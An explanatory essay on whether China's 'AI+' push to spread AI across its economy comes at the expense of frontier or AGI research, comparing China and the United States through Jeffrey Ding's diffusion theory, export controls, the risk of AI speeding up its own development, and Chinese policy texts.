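# Does China's Push for Economy-Wide AI Deployment Come at the Expense of AGI Research? Evidence and the Comparison with the United States

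## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

China and the United States have the world's two largest AI industries, but their public plans for the technology differ. China's main policy, usually called AI+, promotes the use of AI. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council, China's cabinet, called for uptake of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In the United States, the largest sums are private. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that five companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which includes the developer xAI) could spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other equipment. Some of the best-known American developers, especially OpenAI, say openly that they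 are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI).

China may have chosen to spread AI through its economy at the expense of AGI research, as these two facts suggest, but the contrast alone cannot establish this. The same Chinese document also supports basic research in AI theory and very large computing clusters. On the American side, most of Amazon's spending goes to its cloud business, which rents computing power to other firms. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly scoreboard of this spending, counted no mentions of "superintelligence" for either Amazon or Google in the third quarter of 2026.

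### The basic terms

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, public services and households. The refrigerator, for example, took decades to reach most kitchens. AI diffuses when a county hospital starts using a model to draft discharge notes, or when a parts factory uses one to schedule its machines. Diffusion is hard to measure. A survey can count firms that have tried AI, workers who use it weekly or robots on a factory floor. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that comparisons of China and the United States contradict one another depending on the survey and its criteria.

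*Frontier research* is work meant to make the most capable AI models more capable. Applying existing models is not frontier research, however difficult it is. The two can overlap, as when a lab trains its best model to operate a web browser for paying customers.

*AGI* is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Such a system could, for example, do accounts, work on a legal brief and learn an unfamiliar job. Definitions vary. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, set the bar at surpassing people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains, while Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has spoken of performing more than 80% of human capabilities. The Chinese term is also ambiguous, since it can also mean simply "general-purpose AI".

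AGI research is hard to observe directly because the work of making models more capable looks much the same whether or not its funders expect it to lead to AGI. Most of the available evidence is therefore about frontier research, and it is relevant to AGI only to the extent that frontier research leads there.

*Compute* is computing power, mostly specialised chips, and developers need it to train, test and run models. An AI lab has to divide its compute between training and experiments on the one hand and *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer users, on the other. Answering one chatbot question takes very little chip time, but a popular service answers a great many, so the total can be large. Chinese policy documents often use the term "intelligent compute", which the translator of the AI+ text explains typically means computing power designed for AI training, inference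 or use. When a Chinese official announces a large total of intelligent compute, the figure therefore doesn't show how much of it goes to training and experiments.

*Crowding out* happens when one use of a limited resource leaves less of it for another use than there would otherwise have been. If orders fill a bakery's oven all day, the baker makes fewer test loaves. If the oven is free every night, the baker can make the test loaves then, and the orders don't crowd them out. The effect also depends on what would have happened without the orders. If the bakery had sold less bread, it might never have afforded a second oven. In that case the orders lead to more test loaves, which economists call *crowding in*.

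A *general-purpose technology* is one that can improve and be used in nearly every industry. Electricity is the standard example. It first lit streets, and later powered lifts, factory motors and washing machines. If AI is a general-purpose technology, its economic benefit depends heavily on how widely people use it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has built a theory of national power on this point.

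### Export controls and the other meaning of "diffusion"

Export controls are American rules that limit but do not completely ban China's purchase of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In early 2026 the Commerce Department began weighing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, where it had previously presumed that it would refuse, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. In November 2026 the department tightened another part of the system. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

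In the name of one of these rules, "diffusion" means the spread of American chips and models across borders, not the use of AI by American firms and households. The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days in January 2025, to steer and partly restrict that spread. According to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, the rule revised the controls on advanced chips, gave countries allocations of total processing power, and put a new control on the weights (the trained parameters) of certain advanced closed models.

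The AI Diffusion Rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule and would not enforce it (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The text stayed in the regulations into 2026, as ArentFox Schiff noted, and was formally repealed that November (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). A headline about Washington scrapping "diffusion" is therefore about exports, not about whether American hospitals or factories are adopting AI. When Harvard D3, a research institute, calls China's strategy "diffusion-forward", it uses the word in its ordinary sense of deployment across many sectors.

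### Intent, allocation and outcome

Writers on this subject often make three claims without distinguishing them. The claim about *intent* is that Chinese leaders are not aiming for AGI. The claim about *allocation* is that deployment takes money, chips or people away from frontier research. The claim about *outcome* is that Chinese frontier models are weaker as a result.

The bakery example shows that each of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose the city gives a prize for the best loaf. One owner has never cared about the prize, but the oven stands empty half the night, and an apprentice uses it to bake the winner. Only the claim about intent is true there. A second owner wants the prize badly, but customers' orders push half the test loaves out of the oven. The bakery wins anyway because the baker needs few attempts, so only the claim about allocation is true.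 A third owner also wants the prize and gives the test loaves all the oven time they need, but insists that every new recipe also suit the morning customers, who like soft, cheap bread. The bakery loses because of that requirement, even though serving customers took no time from its experiments, so only the claim about outcome is true.

If the best Chinese model trails the best American one by some months, the push for deployment could be the cause, but so could a shortage of chips or money. The claim about outcome therefore requires showing both that the gap exists and that deployment contributed to it, which is much harder to show.

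Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and using evidence for one to support another leads to errors. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, drew on a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, at which Xi Jinping, the party's leader, stressed practical application. Rinehart concluded that China's race is to embed AI throughout its economy "rather than competing for AGI breakthroughs". The session is decent evidence of what the leadership wants, or wants people to hear. It doesn't show how DeepSeek, one of China's leading labs, divides its chips between customers and experiments, so reading the conclusion as a finding about research effort confuses what the leadership intends with how labs allocate their resources.

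ChinaTalk was more careful in an early 2025 essay that staged a debate on whether China is racing to AGI. The essay considered only intent, not capability. It also pointed out that the question wrongly treats China as a single actor. Some founders of Chinese start-ups talk about AGI much as their American counterparts do, while officials favour practical gains and investors waver. Any claim about Chinese intent should therefore specify whose intent it means, because a lab can focus almost entirely on AGI even if the government has little interest in it.

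### The counterfactual test

The question is whether China would have more frontier research without its deployment policy. Answering it requires comparing China as it is with an alternative that nobody can observe.

Applying it means imagining that the State Council had never issued AI+ but that export controls, investors, engineers, customers and everything else had stayed the same. If Chinese labs would then have trained larger models or run more experiments, the policy crowds out frontier research. If they would have done about as much, the policy does not reduce it, even if official language heavily favors deployment. They might even have done less, because they would have lost revenue, user data or political backing that deployment brings them.

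Under this test, a provincial grant for farm drones crowds out AGI research only if some of the money would otherwise have reached a frontier lab, or if the grant ties up engineers or chips that such a lab would have used. Much government spending on diffusion would not meet that condition. Large sums for deployment and small sums for AGI therefore reflect priorities, but they are weaker evidence of a trade-off than they appear.

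Deployment also differs from deployment *policy*. People use chatbots without government prompting, and the companies that run them have to find the chips. Meta has no state adoption target to meet, yet in remarks that Fitzgerald reproduced, the company described Muse, its AI agent, as "very compute-intensive to run" in the near term. A Chinese lab with a popular product faces the same demand for compute. If serving customers uses up the chips it needs for research, commercial demand is crowding out that research, and this would continue even if Beijing withdrew all its targets.

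A third difficulty is that the policy may be a response to scarcity. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, reads China's latest national plan as a sign that American export controls are pushing the government to get more output from the hardware it already has. CSIS similarly says the thinking behind China's approach is that models tailored to particular commercial needs should bring returns sooner than frontier models, and could do so even if China's best models and hardware lag behind. If a chip shortage helped produce the emphasis on deployment, deployment and weak frontier research would appear together without one causing the other, and removing the policy would not end the shortage.

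Nobody can test how much AGI research China would do without its deployment push, so any answer has to rest on indirect signs. The most useful are whether research and customers compete for the same chips inside a lab, and what a lab does when it gets more chips or money.

### Three positions

Analysts fall into roughly three camps. The *deployment first* camp holds that China has put using AI ahead of pursuing AGI. It includes Rinehart, former Google head Eric Schmidt and the writer Selina Xu. According to CSIS, Schmidt and Xu argue that AGI distracts American technology firms while China prioritizes near-term applications. They are criticizing the United States, and someone who holds this position can think that China has chosen well.

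The *both at once* camp denies that China has made such a choice. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an October 2025 analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues that the party-state treats frontier breakthroughs and diffusion as two pillars of one strategy, "mutually reinforcing, not competing".

The *constrained by chips* camp holds that the State Council's plans matter less than what Chinese labs can buy. Brookings, another Washington think tank, attributes the shortage of compute at these labs, particularly start-ups, to export controls and limited capital.

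The camps tend to differ on whether China would do more frontier research without the deployment policy. The "deployment first" view suggests it would, though Schmidt and Xu's argument does not strictly require this. The "both at once" view suggests it would do no more, and possibly less. The "constrained by chips" view suggests it would do about the same amount, because chips would be short either way.

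The positions overlap, though. A push for deployment can crowd out AGI research only if the two compete for something scarce, such as chips. Someone can therefore believe both that chips are the main limit on Chinese labs and that policy steers the few they have toward deployment. The sharper disagreement is over whether chips are the real limit. In ChinaTalk's staged debate, one side argued that Chinese companies would build giant clusters if they could get the chips. The other replied that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small clusters, many of them underused, and that it lacked belief in AGI.

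## The theory that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

The most developed reason a government might have for putting deployment ahead of AGI comes from Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that after past technological revolutions, the leading economy was the one that used the new technology most widely, which was often not the one that had invented it. If the same holds for AI, a country could reach AGI second and still gain more from AI than the country that reached it first.

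### How adoption changes the balance of power

Ding argues that small differences in productivity growth, kept up for decades, decide which economy pulls ahead. Productivity is how much an economy produces from its labour and capital. A new technology raises productivity only where people use it, so a general-purpose technology, which many industries can use, can raise it across a whole economy. These gains come late because each industry has to find its own uses for the technology, rearrange its work and train its staff.

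By then the invention has usually crossed borders. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024), Ding said that one nation can hardly corner all the innovations in a foundational technology such as electricity or computing. *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding's 2023 testimony to a congressional commission, cited an estimate that 93% of the growth in rich countries' total factor productivity (the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital cannot explain) came from knowledge that originated abroad. If most countries can eventually obtain an invention, the difference between them is how thoroughly they use it.

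Ding was arguing against an older explanation, the *leading sector* account, which holds that a country rises by inventing first in a few fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles or steel, and keeping a near-monopoly there. It profits while its rivals are still learning, so the gains come early and from a narrow part of the economy. Leaders who believe this will fund cutting-edge research, cultivate star inventors and try to stop secrets from leaking. Ding instead recommends training large numbers of ordinary engineers and helping firms in ordinary industries use existing technology. *From Laboratory to Hegemony* (2024), a review of the book from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, likens the leading-sector view to a sprint and Ding's to a marathon.

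China leads in electric vehicles, but Ding told China Leadership Monitor that people who expect them to change China's long-run growth have fallen into the leading-sector trap. Advances in AI are changing electric vehicles, for instance by predicting when parts will need maintenance, but the reverse is not true.

Ding argues that countries adopt a new technology at different speeds mostly because of education. His book uses the term *skill infrastructure* for the schools, courses and training schemes that give more people the engineering skills to fit a new technology to the work of, for example, a shipyard or a hospital. These programs and institutions also pass information between the people who make the technology and the industries that apply it, so that each learns what the other needs. Skill infrastructure took the form of mechanics' institutes with night lectures in the first industrial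 revolution, and of computer science degrees in the age of computing.

### The historical cases

British productivity and industrial output began to rise steeply only decades after the spinning jenny and the water frame appeared, as FAI recounts. This timing doesn't fit the view that a few inventors and a few industries, chiefly cotton and iron, produced Britain's industrial revolution of about 1780 to 1840. Ding credits the slower spread of factories and machinery across many trades, together with a growing supply of mechanics and engineers, with moving Britain ahead of France and the Netherlands.

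The United States came out ahead in the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, even though Germany had the star chemists and dominant chemical industry that proponents of the leading-sector account point to. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, describes the explanation in Ding's book, which is that American firms applied basic chemical processes across many industries and spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through manufacturing.

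Japan in the 1980s is a harder test because the two accounts predict different outcomes. Japanese firms led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, so on the leading-sector account Japan should have overtaken the United States. It didn't, and its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. Ding's most telling evidence is that Japan's productivity growth kept pace with America's in industries that produced information technology but fell far behind in industries that used it heavily, such as banking and retail.

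The Soviet Union is the extreme case of a country that invented well and adopted badly. Ding (2024) uses it in the academic article *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* to show how analysts go wrong when they look only at invention. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in the 1950s, and by 1970 it spent a larger share of its output on research and development (R&D) than any other country. It was also producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. Many Western observers concluded that it was becoming a technological giant. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, an essay Ding wrote for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), reports two assessments that cast doubt on this view. One compared countries across nine fields of technology and ranked the Soviet Union best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them. The other, from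 the CIA in 1969, found no major branch of Soviet industry in which the technology in ordinary use matched Western levels. By the 1970s Soviet productivity growth was slowing.

The cases are a good reason not to watch only the inventors. They are less useful for judging how far a country can fall behind in invention before adoption stops making up for it, because every country in them was a serious inventor and none rose on adoption alone while far from the frontier.

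### Measuring invention and adoption

Ding calls a country's ability to produce new-to-the-world advances its *innovation capacity*, and its ability to spread advances through the economy its *diffusion capacity*. To measure them, Ding used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization ranks countries on dozens of indicators. Ding classed the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms as innovation indicators, and links between businesses and universities as a diffusion indicator. Ding then averaged each country's ranks within each group, so a lower number is better.

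China came out almost level with the United States on innovation and about 20 places behind on diffusion. Later that year, in testimony to the Senate's intelligence committee, Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, added figures on cloud computing, which most firms need in order to use AI. The main measures are these:

| Measure | Year of data | China | United States |
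|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, innovation indicators | 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average rank, diffusion indicators | 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Rank for access to and use of information technology | 2017 | 83 | 16 |
| Firms using cloud computing | 2018 | Less than half the American rate | Over 85% |
| Universities with at least one author of a paper at a leading AI conference | 2020–2021 | 29 | 159 |
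| AI papers written jointly by academic and industry researchers | 2015–2019 | Less than half the American number | Most in the world |

Ding uses the count of universities as a rough measure of how many places can train a competent AI engineer. The standard is deliberately low because the theory concerns how widely skills are spread, not elite labs. Chinese businesses had also been slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and factory software. Ding acknowledged exceptions, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail, but thought they misled observers about China's adoption of other technologies.

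Ding justifies giving diffusion so much weight by citing a study of which indicators best track later productivity growth. Measures of how widely information about new products and processes circulates did better than research spending and patent rates. That supports the general approach, but the particular numbers have weaknesses. Both countries rank lower on diffusion than on innovation (China by 33 places, the United States by 15), so part of China's deficit is shared. The figures are also old. The rank of 83rd, which Ding was still citing in 2024, comes from a 2017 report, and nearly everything in the table predates ChatGPT. The measures show how well China had absorbed earlier technologies, which is only a partial guide to how well it will absorb AI.

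### The weak adopter with an adoption strategy

Ding concluded that China had a "diffusion deficit", and that Washington should worry less about China overtaking it and more about the risks of a long Chinese economic slowdown. An essay in China Leadership Monitor found an "AI implementation gap" for similar reasons, and also cited regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled practitioners. This was the expert view through 2024. But within months of the State Council setting out the AI+ targets in August 2025, many analysts were describing diffusion as what China does best.

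Both descriptions can be right. China may have improved since Ding's data were collected, which newer adoption figures could show. Or Beijing may have made adoption a national programme because it was weak there. In that case the targets are evidence of what leaders want, and China still has to build the capacity to meet them.

Ding also had doubts about the method of AI+, though he recommends its goal. In the 2024 interview with China Leadership Monitor, he warned that the more China returned to party-led development, the worse it would be at adopting AI at scale. Central direction can build a railway network, but a general-purpose technology has to reach millions of small and medium-sized businesses with different needs, and Ding thinks market forces do that better. The Soviet Union, which lacked such markets, is again the cautionary example.

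Harvard scholars Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire make the most detailed case for the Chinese method in an April 2026 working paper. They call China's strategy "diffusion-forward" and focus on factories and robots more than chatbots. *The AI Race Goes Global*, a summary from the HBS AI Institute, gives their explanation of why the two countries differ. The United States has a service economy and plentiful private capital, and its companies treat AI mainly as an aid to mental work, with AGI as the ultimate goal. China has the world's largest manufacturing sector, and its leaders treat AI as an input to production.

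Chen and Rithmire call China an "investor-state" because the government not only regulates companies but also buys shares in them, through more than 2,000 investment funds. Beijing announces a broad aim, and local governments set their own targets and commit their own money. Their example is UBTECH Robotics, a Shenzhen company that makes humanoid robots. The city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in UBTECH so that its robots would join the supply chains of local carmakers. UBTECH's plant there reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December.

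Producing a thousand robots in six months is impressive, but that figure doesn't show how many car plants have reorganised their work around the robots, or whether output per worker rose. Humanoid robots could become a leading sector in Ding's sense, a glamorous industry in which China sells a great deal while its ordinary firms change little. Chen raised a similar concern in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, saying that industrial robotics could plausibly repeat the history of solar panels and electric cars, with rapid growth, falling prices, overcapacity and surging exports. Chen and Rithmire also note that AI deployment in China is still concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai, far from the economy-wide adoption that Ding has in mind.

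### A theory about power, not about a trade-off

Neither account implies that China has given up frontier research for deployment. Ding claims that adoption does more than invention to make a country powerful. Whether adoption reduces invention is a separate question, and most of what Ding writes about it suggests that it does not. In the 2023 testimony to the commission, Ding said that the two capacities often rise and fall together. A country that pioneers a method has a head start in spreading it, and a country that wants to absorb foreign inventions needs people with hands-on knowledge of how they work. Ding called the two "entangled, overlapping processes".

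Ding's testimony describes the opposite trade-off, citing evidence that the Chinese government's preference for R&D had sometimes held back adoption and broad education. In 2018, China's public spending on education was a smaller share of its economy than in Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, while its R&D share was far larger.

Chen likewise told the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia that AGI and diffusion are not contradictory, and called breakthroughs in frontier models "arguably the most important upstream variable". Robot makers, for example, would benefit more from better models of the physical world than from another subsidy. Their robots' hands are still clumsy, and the models that run them learned mostly from text, whereas a robot on a production line has to judge distances and anticipate moving objects. UBTECH spends an average of 62.4% of its revenue on R&D, according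 to the HBS AI Institute, so even a prominent example of deployment does a good deal of research, though not on the general models that might lead to AGI.

Ding's theory does make it more plausible that Chinese leaders would decide to put deployment first. A leader who accepts the theory has less reason to fear coming second at the frontier, since the invention will arrive anyway and the country can still win the larger gains from spreading it. But the theory is not evidence that Chinese leaders made that decision, or that any lab lost chips or money as a result.

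### Objections from other scholars

In the 2025 roundtable, the reviewers accepted that scholars had paid too much attention to invention. Their main complaint was that the theory is easier to apply to the past than to the future. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, pointed out that it works only if one can tell in advance which technology is general-purpose. If green energy turns out to spread more widely than AI, a country that prepared for AI will have built the wrong institutions. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, made a similar point about skills. They argued that because the book does not specify which arrangements of schools and firms work, one could conclude that a country's institutions must have been good simply because it adopted a technology quickly.

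Ding conceded much of the point about institutions, saying that their form has varied and only their function has stayed the same. On spotting a general-purpose technology early, he cited work that counts how many different classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. The difficulty of early identification is now a somewhat weaker objection for AI, since people in very different occupations already use it. The objection about skills matters more here, because the theory doesn't specify in advance how a country should build them, so it can't be used to judge whether AI+ is the right kind of programme.

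David Kang of the University of Southern California offered a different explanation of the Japanese case. Japan had about a third as many people as the United States by Kang's count, or about half by Ding's, so it would have needed two or three times America's output per person to match America's total output. China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of America's output per person. Ding replied that population alone is a poor measure of power and that Japan was a real rival. Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, with output per person at about 85% of the American level, while China's economy today is at around 65% of the size of America's.

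Faster adoption of computers would probably not have carried Japan past a country with twice its population, so Japan is weaker evidence for the theory than it first seems. But population can't explain why Japan kept up in making information technology and fell behind in using it. By Kang's arithmetic, even mediocre adoption across China's 1.4 billion people could produce the world's largest economy.

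The historian Victor Seow of Harvard asked what counts as successful uptake, and by whose measure. Systems that look coherent from a distance are often uneven up close, and governments tend to overstate them. This applies to the uptake targets in AI+, because an official who has to report a percentage can count a factory that bought a licence and never used it. Wei and Solingen added that the theory deals mostly with conditions inside countries and may undervalue their dependence on foreign technology. This matters for China because adopting AI requires chips that another government may refuse to sell.

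Ding's theory is about long-run economic growth. He told the Senate committee that it has less bearing on prestige, control of supply chains and military power, where it may be right to look first at who invents a technology. Much of Washington's anxiety about AGI concerns military power, so a reader could accept the whole theory and still think the frontier matters most for security.

### If AI speeds up its own development

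Wei and Solingen also asked whether AI might be a special case. The historical pattern depends on inventions reaching rivals before the inventor can build a decisive lead, and on adoption taking decades. Both conditions could fail if AI systems, unlike electricity, can do the research that produces better versions of the technology, which people in the field call *recursive self-improvement*.

A simplified example shows how the lead might grow. Suppose two labs follow the same path, one of them six months behind. If both work at a steady pace, the gap between their best models stays the same. Now suppose AI assistance doubles the leader's pace, so it does in six months what used to take a year. The follower gets the same boost six months later. It is still six months behind, but its best model now trails by twice as much. The gap then stops growing unless the pace keeps rising or the follower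 gets less of the boost, perhaps because it has too few chips to run as many AI researchers.

The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic is a leading American developer. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on performance, including that of unreleased models, and on computing power, staffing and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

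That is a large effect, but the estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Most of the tasks had clear answers, which makes them easier for AI than much real work. Outsiders can't check the reasoning in full, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The redactions also suggest that the case rests on more than the public numbers.

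METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which may be the more important finding for the compounding argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from this that full self-improvement could be less than a year away on a simple extrapolation, but grants that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

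METR's assessment supports the claim that AI now speeds up AI research, at least at the one American company METR studied, but it did not measure that company's lead over anyone. The claim that a small lead will therefore become decisive is still a prediction. Whether it comes true depends partly on whether Chinese labs can automate their own research and on how quickly the results leak. Ding's point about inventions crossing borders still applies to a model that improves quickly, unless it improves faster than others can copy it.

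Chen answers the objection by arguing that a capability still has to be put to use. He told the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia that even AGI would not by itself produce successful deployment across the physical economy. Shipyards would still have to retool, and hospitals would have to be persuaded to change their procedures. Tesla arguably had the world's most advanced self-driving system, but it still needed years of work on factories and suppliers before it could mass-produce competitive cars.

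The reply is strongest for factories, where machines take time to build and mistakes are expensive. It is weaker for work done entirely on computers. Ding's theory holds that a country needs a broad base of engineers to fit and adapt a technology, but here a sufficiently capable AI could do much of that work. A country short of engineers could then catch up in adoption by using better models. The reply is weakest for uses that need hardly any diffusion, such as a cyberattack, where one copy of the AI used by the right people may be enough.

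## What Chinese policy documents say about AGI and deployment

Ding's theory would give Chinese leaders a reason to put deployment first. The best public evidence of whether they have is what the party and government tell their own officials. The State Council issues plans that ministries and provinces must carry out. The Politburo sometimes meets to set policy or hear expert lectures, and the state news agency Xinhua publishes a summary. Party publications such as the newspaper *People's Daily* and the journal *Qiushi* explain official thinking but carry less authority than a plan or a Politburo summary.

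### The 2017 plan and Xi's 2018 remarks

The State Council opened its *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, 2017) by warning that developed countries were trying to take the lead in AI. It wanted China to build a first-mover advantage. According to China Justice Observer (2017), the plan's three goals were for China to keep pace with the world's best in AI by 2020, achieve a major breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and lead the world in AI theory, technology and application by 2030.

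Chinese policy therefore promoted both research and use from the start. Analysts dispute whether the research goal was AGI. The Jamestown Foundation argues that it was, citing the plan's reference to mathematical models and theory of 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI, and its call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". Neither phrase is strong evidence. The first names a topic for theorists, not a system that the state intends to build. The second could also describe narrow AI, because a model generalises when it does well on cases outside its training data, and even a face-recognition system has to do that. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, says that Chinese leaders at the time understood AI mainly through specific applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation.

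In October 2018 Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI and called for frontier research. He urged scientists to venture into the field's "uncharted zones" and aim for disruptive breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems. Jamestown calls his remarks a blueprint that presupposed AGI, although Xi did not use the term.

Xi also had the economy in mind. In Jamestown's translation of one key sentence, he calls AI a lever for winning the global technology competition and a resource for "leapfrog development". The Chinese original, which Jamestown prints alongside, goes on to mention industrial upgrading and a leap in productivity, but the translation omits both.

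### What 通用人工智能 means

China's top leaders first used the term 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to ChinaTalk, the Politburo stressed the need to develop it and to build an innovation ecosystem around it.

In 通用人工智能, the last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". The first two, 通用, mean "general" as in "for general use", the opposite of 专用, "special-purpose". In June 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) told its units to plan for both 通用 large models and 专用 ones for particular industries. Here, a 通用 model is one like ChatGPT, which people can use for many things, whether or not it comes near human ability. A reader can therefore take 通用人工智能 to mean either general-purpose AI or AGI. Some Chinese executives use the English abbreviation instead, as Alibaba's Eddie Wu did when he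 said "AGI" in the middle of a Chinese sentence.

A couple of months after the Politburo meeting, *People's Daily* published an opinion article that referred to it and explained the term. The writer contrasted specialised AI with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many tasks, and said general-purpose AI was in its "early stages". The writer did not mention machines that are smarter than people. In ChinaTalk's essay, a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", the Skeptic gives this article a lot of weight because party media often clarify major announcements afterwards.

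The timing also supports the modest reading. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, so "develop 通用人工智能" may have meant little more than "build something like ChatGPT". But the article is ambiguous. The contrast between specialised and general systems is also a common way to introduce AGI. And if general-purpose AI was still in its early stages after ChatGPT, the writer presumably expected it to advance much further.

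*People's Daily* has also published the more ambitious view. In February 2025 Gao Wen, head of the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory, wrote there that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong". Strong AI is much closer to what "AGI" means in English. Gao had once briefed Xi on the subject.

Other parts of the government did not behave as though the Politburo had ordered a race to human-level AI. In the same month as the meeting, the internet regulator proposed that developers of generative AI guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, a standard the Carnegie Endowment calls effectively impossible to meet. The regulator softened the rules by July, after scholars and companies objected. MIIT made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round, but grouped it with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described involved data centres with just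 1,024 AI chips. Several cities and provinces also started programmes under that name, many aimed at uses such as health care and traffic.

### The April 2025 study session

Xi led another Politburo session on AI in April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's R1 model put a Chinese lab close to the frontier. He called for advances in basic theory, methods and tools, and for AI hardware and software under China's control. He also wanted companies to take the lead in connecting AI research with industry, and he wanted traditional industries to upgrade.

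Jamestown interprets the session as a tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable goal, but none of its quotes from Xi mention AGI. Much of its argument rests on the phrase 占领先机、赢得优势, which it translates first as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and later as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". The Chinese is closer to "get in early and gain an edge", which leaders could also say about other technologies, such as batteries.

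Rinehart made the opposite mistake in concluding, from Xi's stress on practical application, that China was not competing for AGI breakthroughs. Xi also asked for basic theory and home-grown chips, which doesn't fit a policy of leaving frontier research to others. His remarks suggest only that he wanted both frontier research and deployment. He did not say which should take priority if they conflicted.

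### The AI+ plan in detail

The State Council completed its AI+ plan on 21 August 2025 and published it five days later. The full text, the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), is an instruction to every province and ministry, with the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, in charge of coordination. It has 14 numbered items. The first six cover areas in which China should use AI:

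- **Science and technology:** large models for scientific research, and a faster route from laboratory results to products. The State Council even wants new methods for philosophy.
- **Industry:** AI in design, testing, production and services, and on farms in the form of drones, robots and crop breeding.
- **Consumption:** AI phones and computers, connected cars, household devices, wearables and digital assistants.
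- **People's livelihoods:** virtual teachers, help with medical diagnosis, elder care and companionship, along with training for workers whose jobs may change.
- **Governance:** city management, public services, disaster warnings, national security and pollution monitoring.
- **Global cooperation:** open-source AI, help for developing countries and a leading role for the United Nations in setting rules.

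The other eight items deal with what all this requires, including data, chips, staff, money, safety and frontier research. In item seven, the State Council asked for work on basic AI theory, new model architectures, more efficient training and inference, and exploration of several technical paths. It added AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters in item nine. In item twelve, it encouraged researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories", much as Xi had in 2018. The State Council set no numerical targets or deadlines for any of this, and it did not mention AGI.

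In the section on science and technology, the State Council says it wants research results to support new applications, and demand for applications to prompt further breakthroughs. This is close to Jamestown's claim that research and deployment reinforce each other, but it concerns the use of AI in fields such as biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G. The State Council doesn't claim here that selling chatbots will help a lab train a better general model.

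#### The 70% and 90% targets

The plan sets numerical targets only for the uptake of smart devices and AI agents, at 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. For 2035, the State Council says only that China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society.

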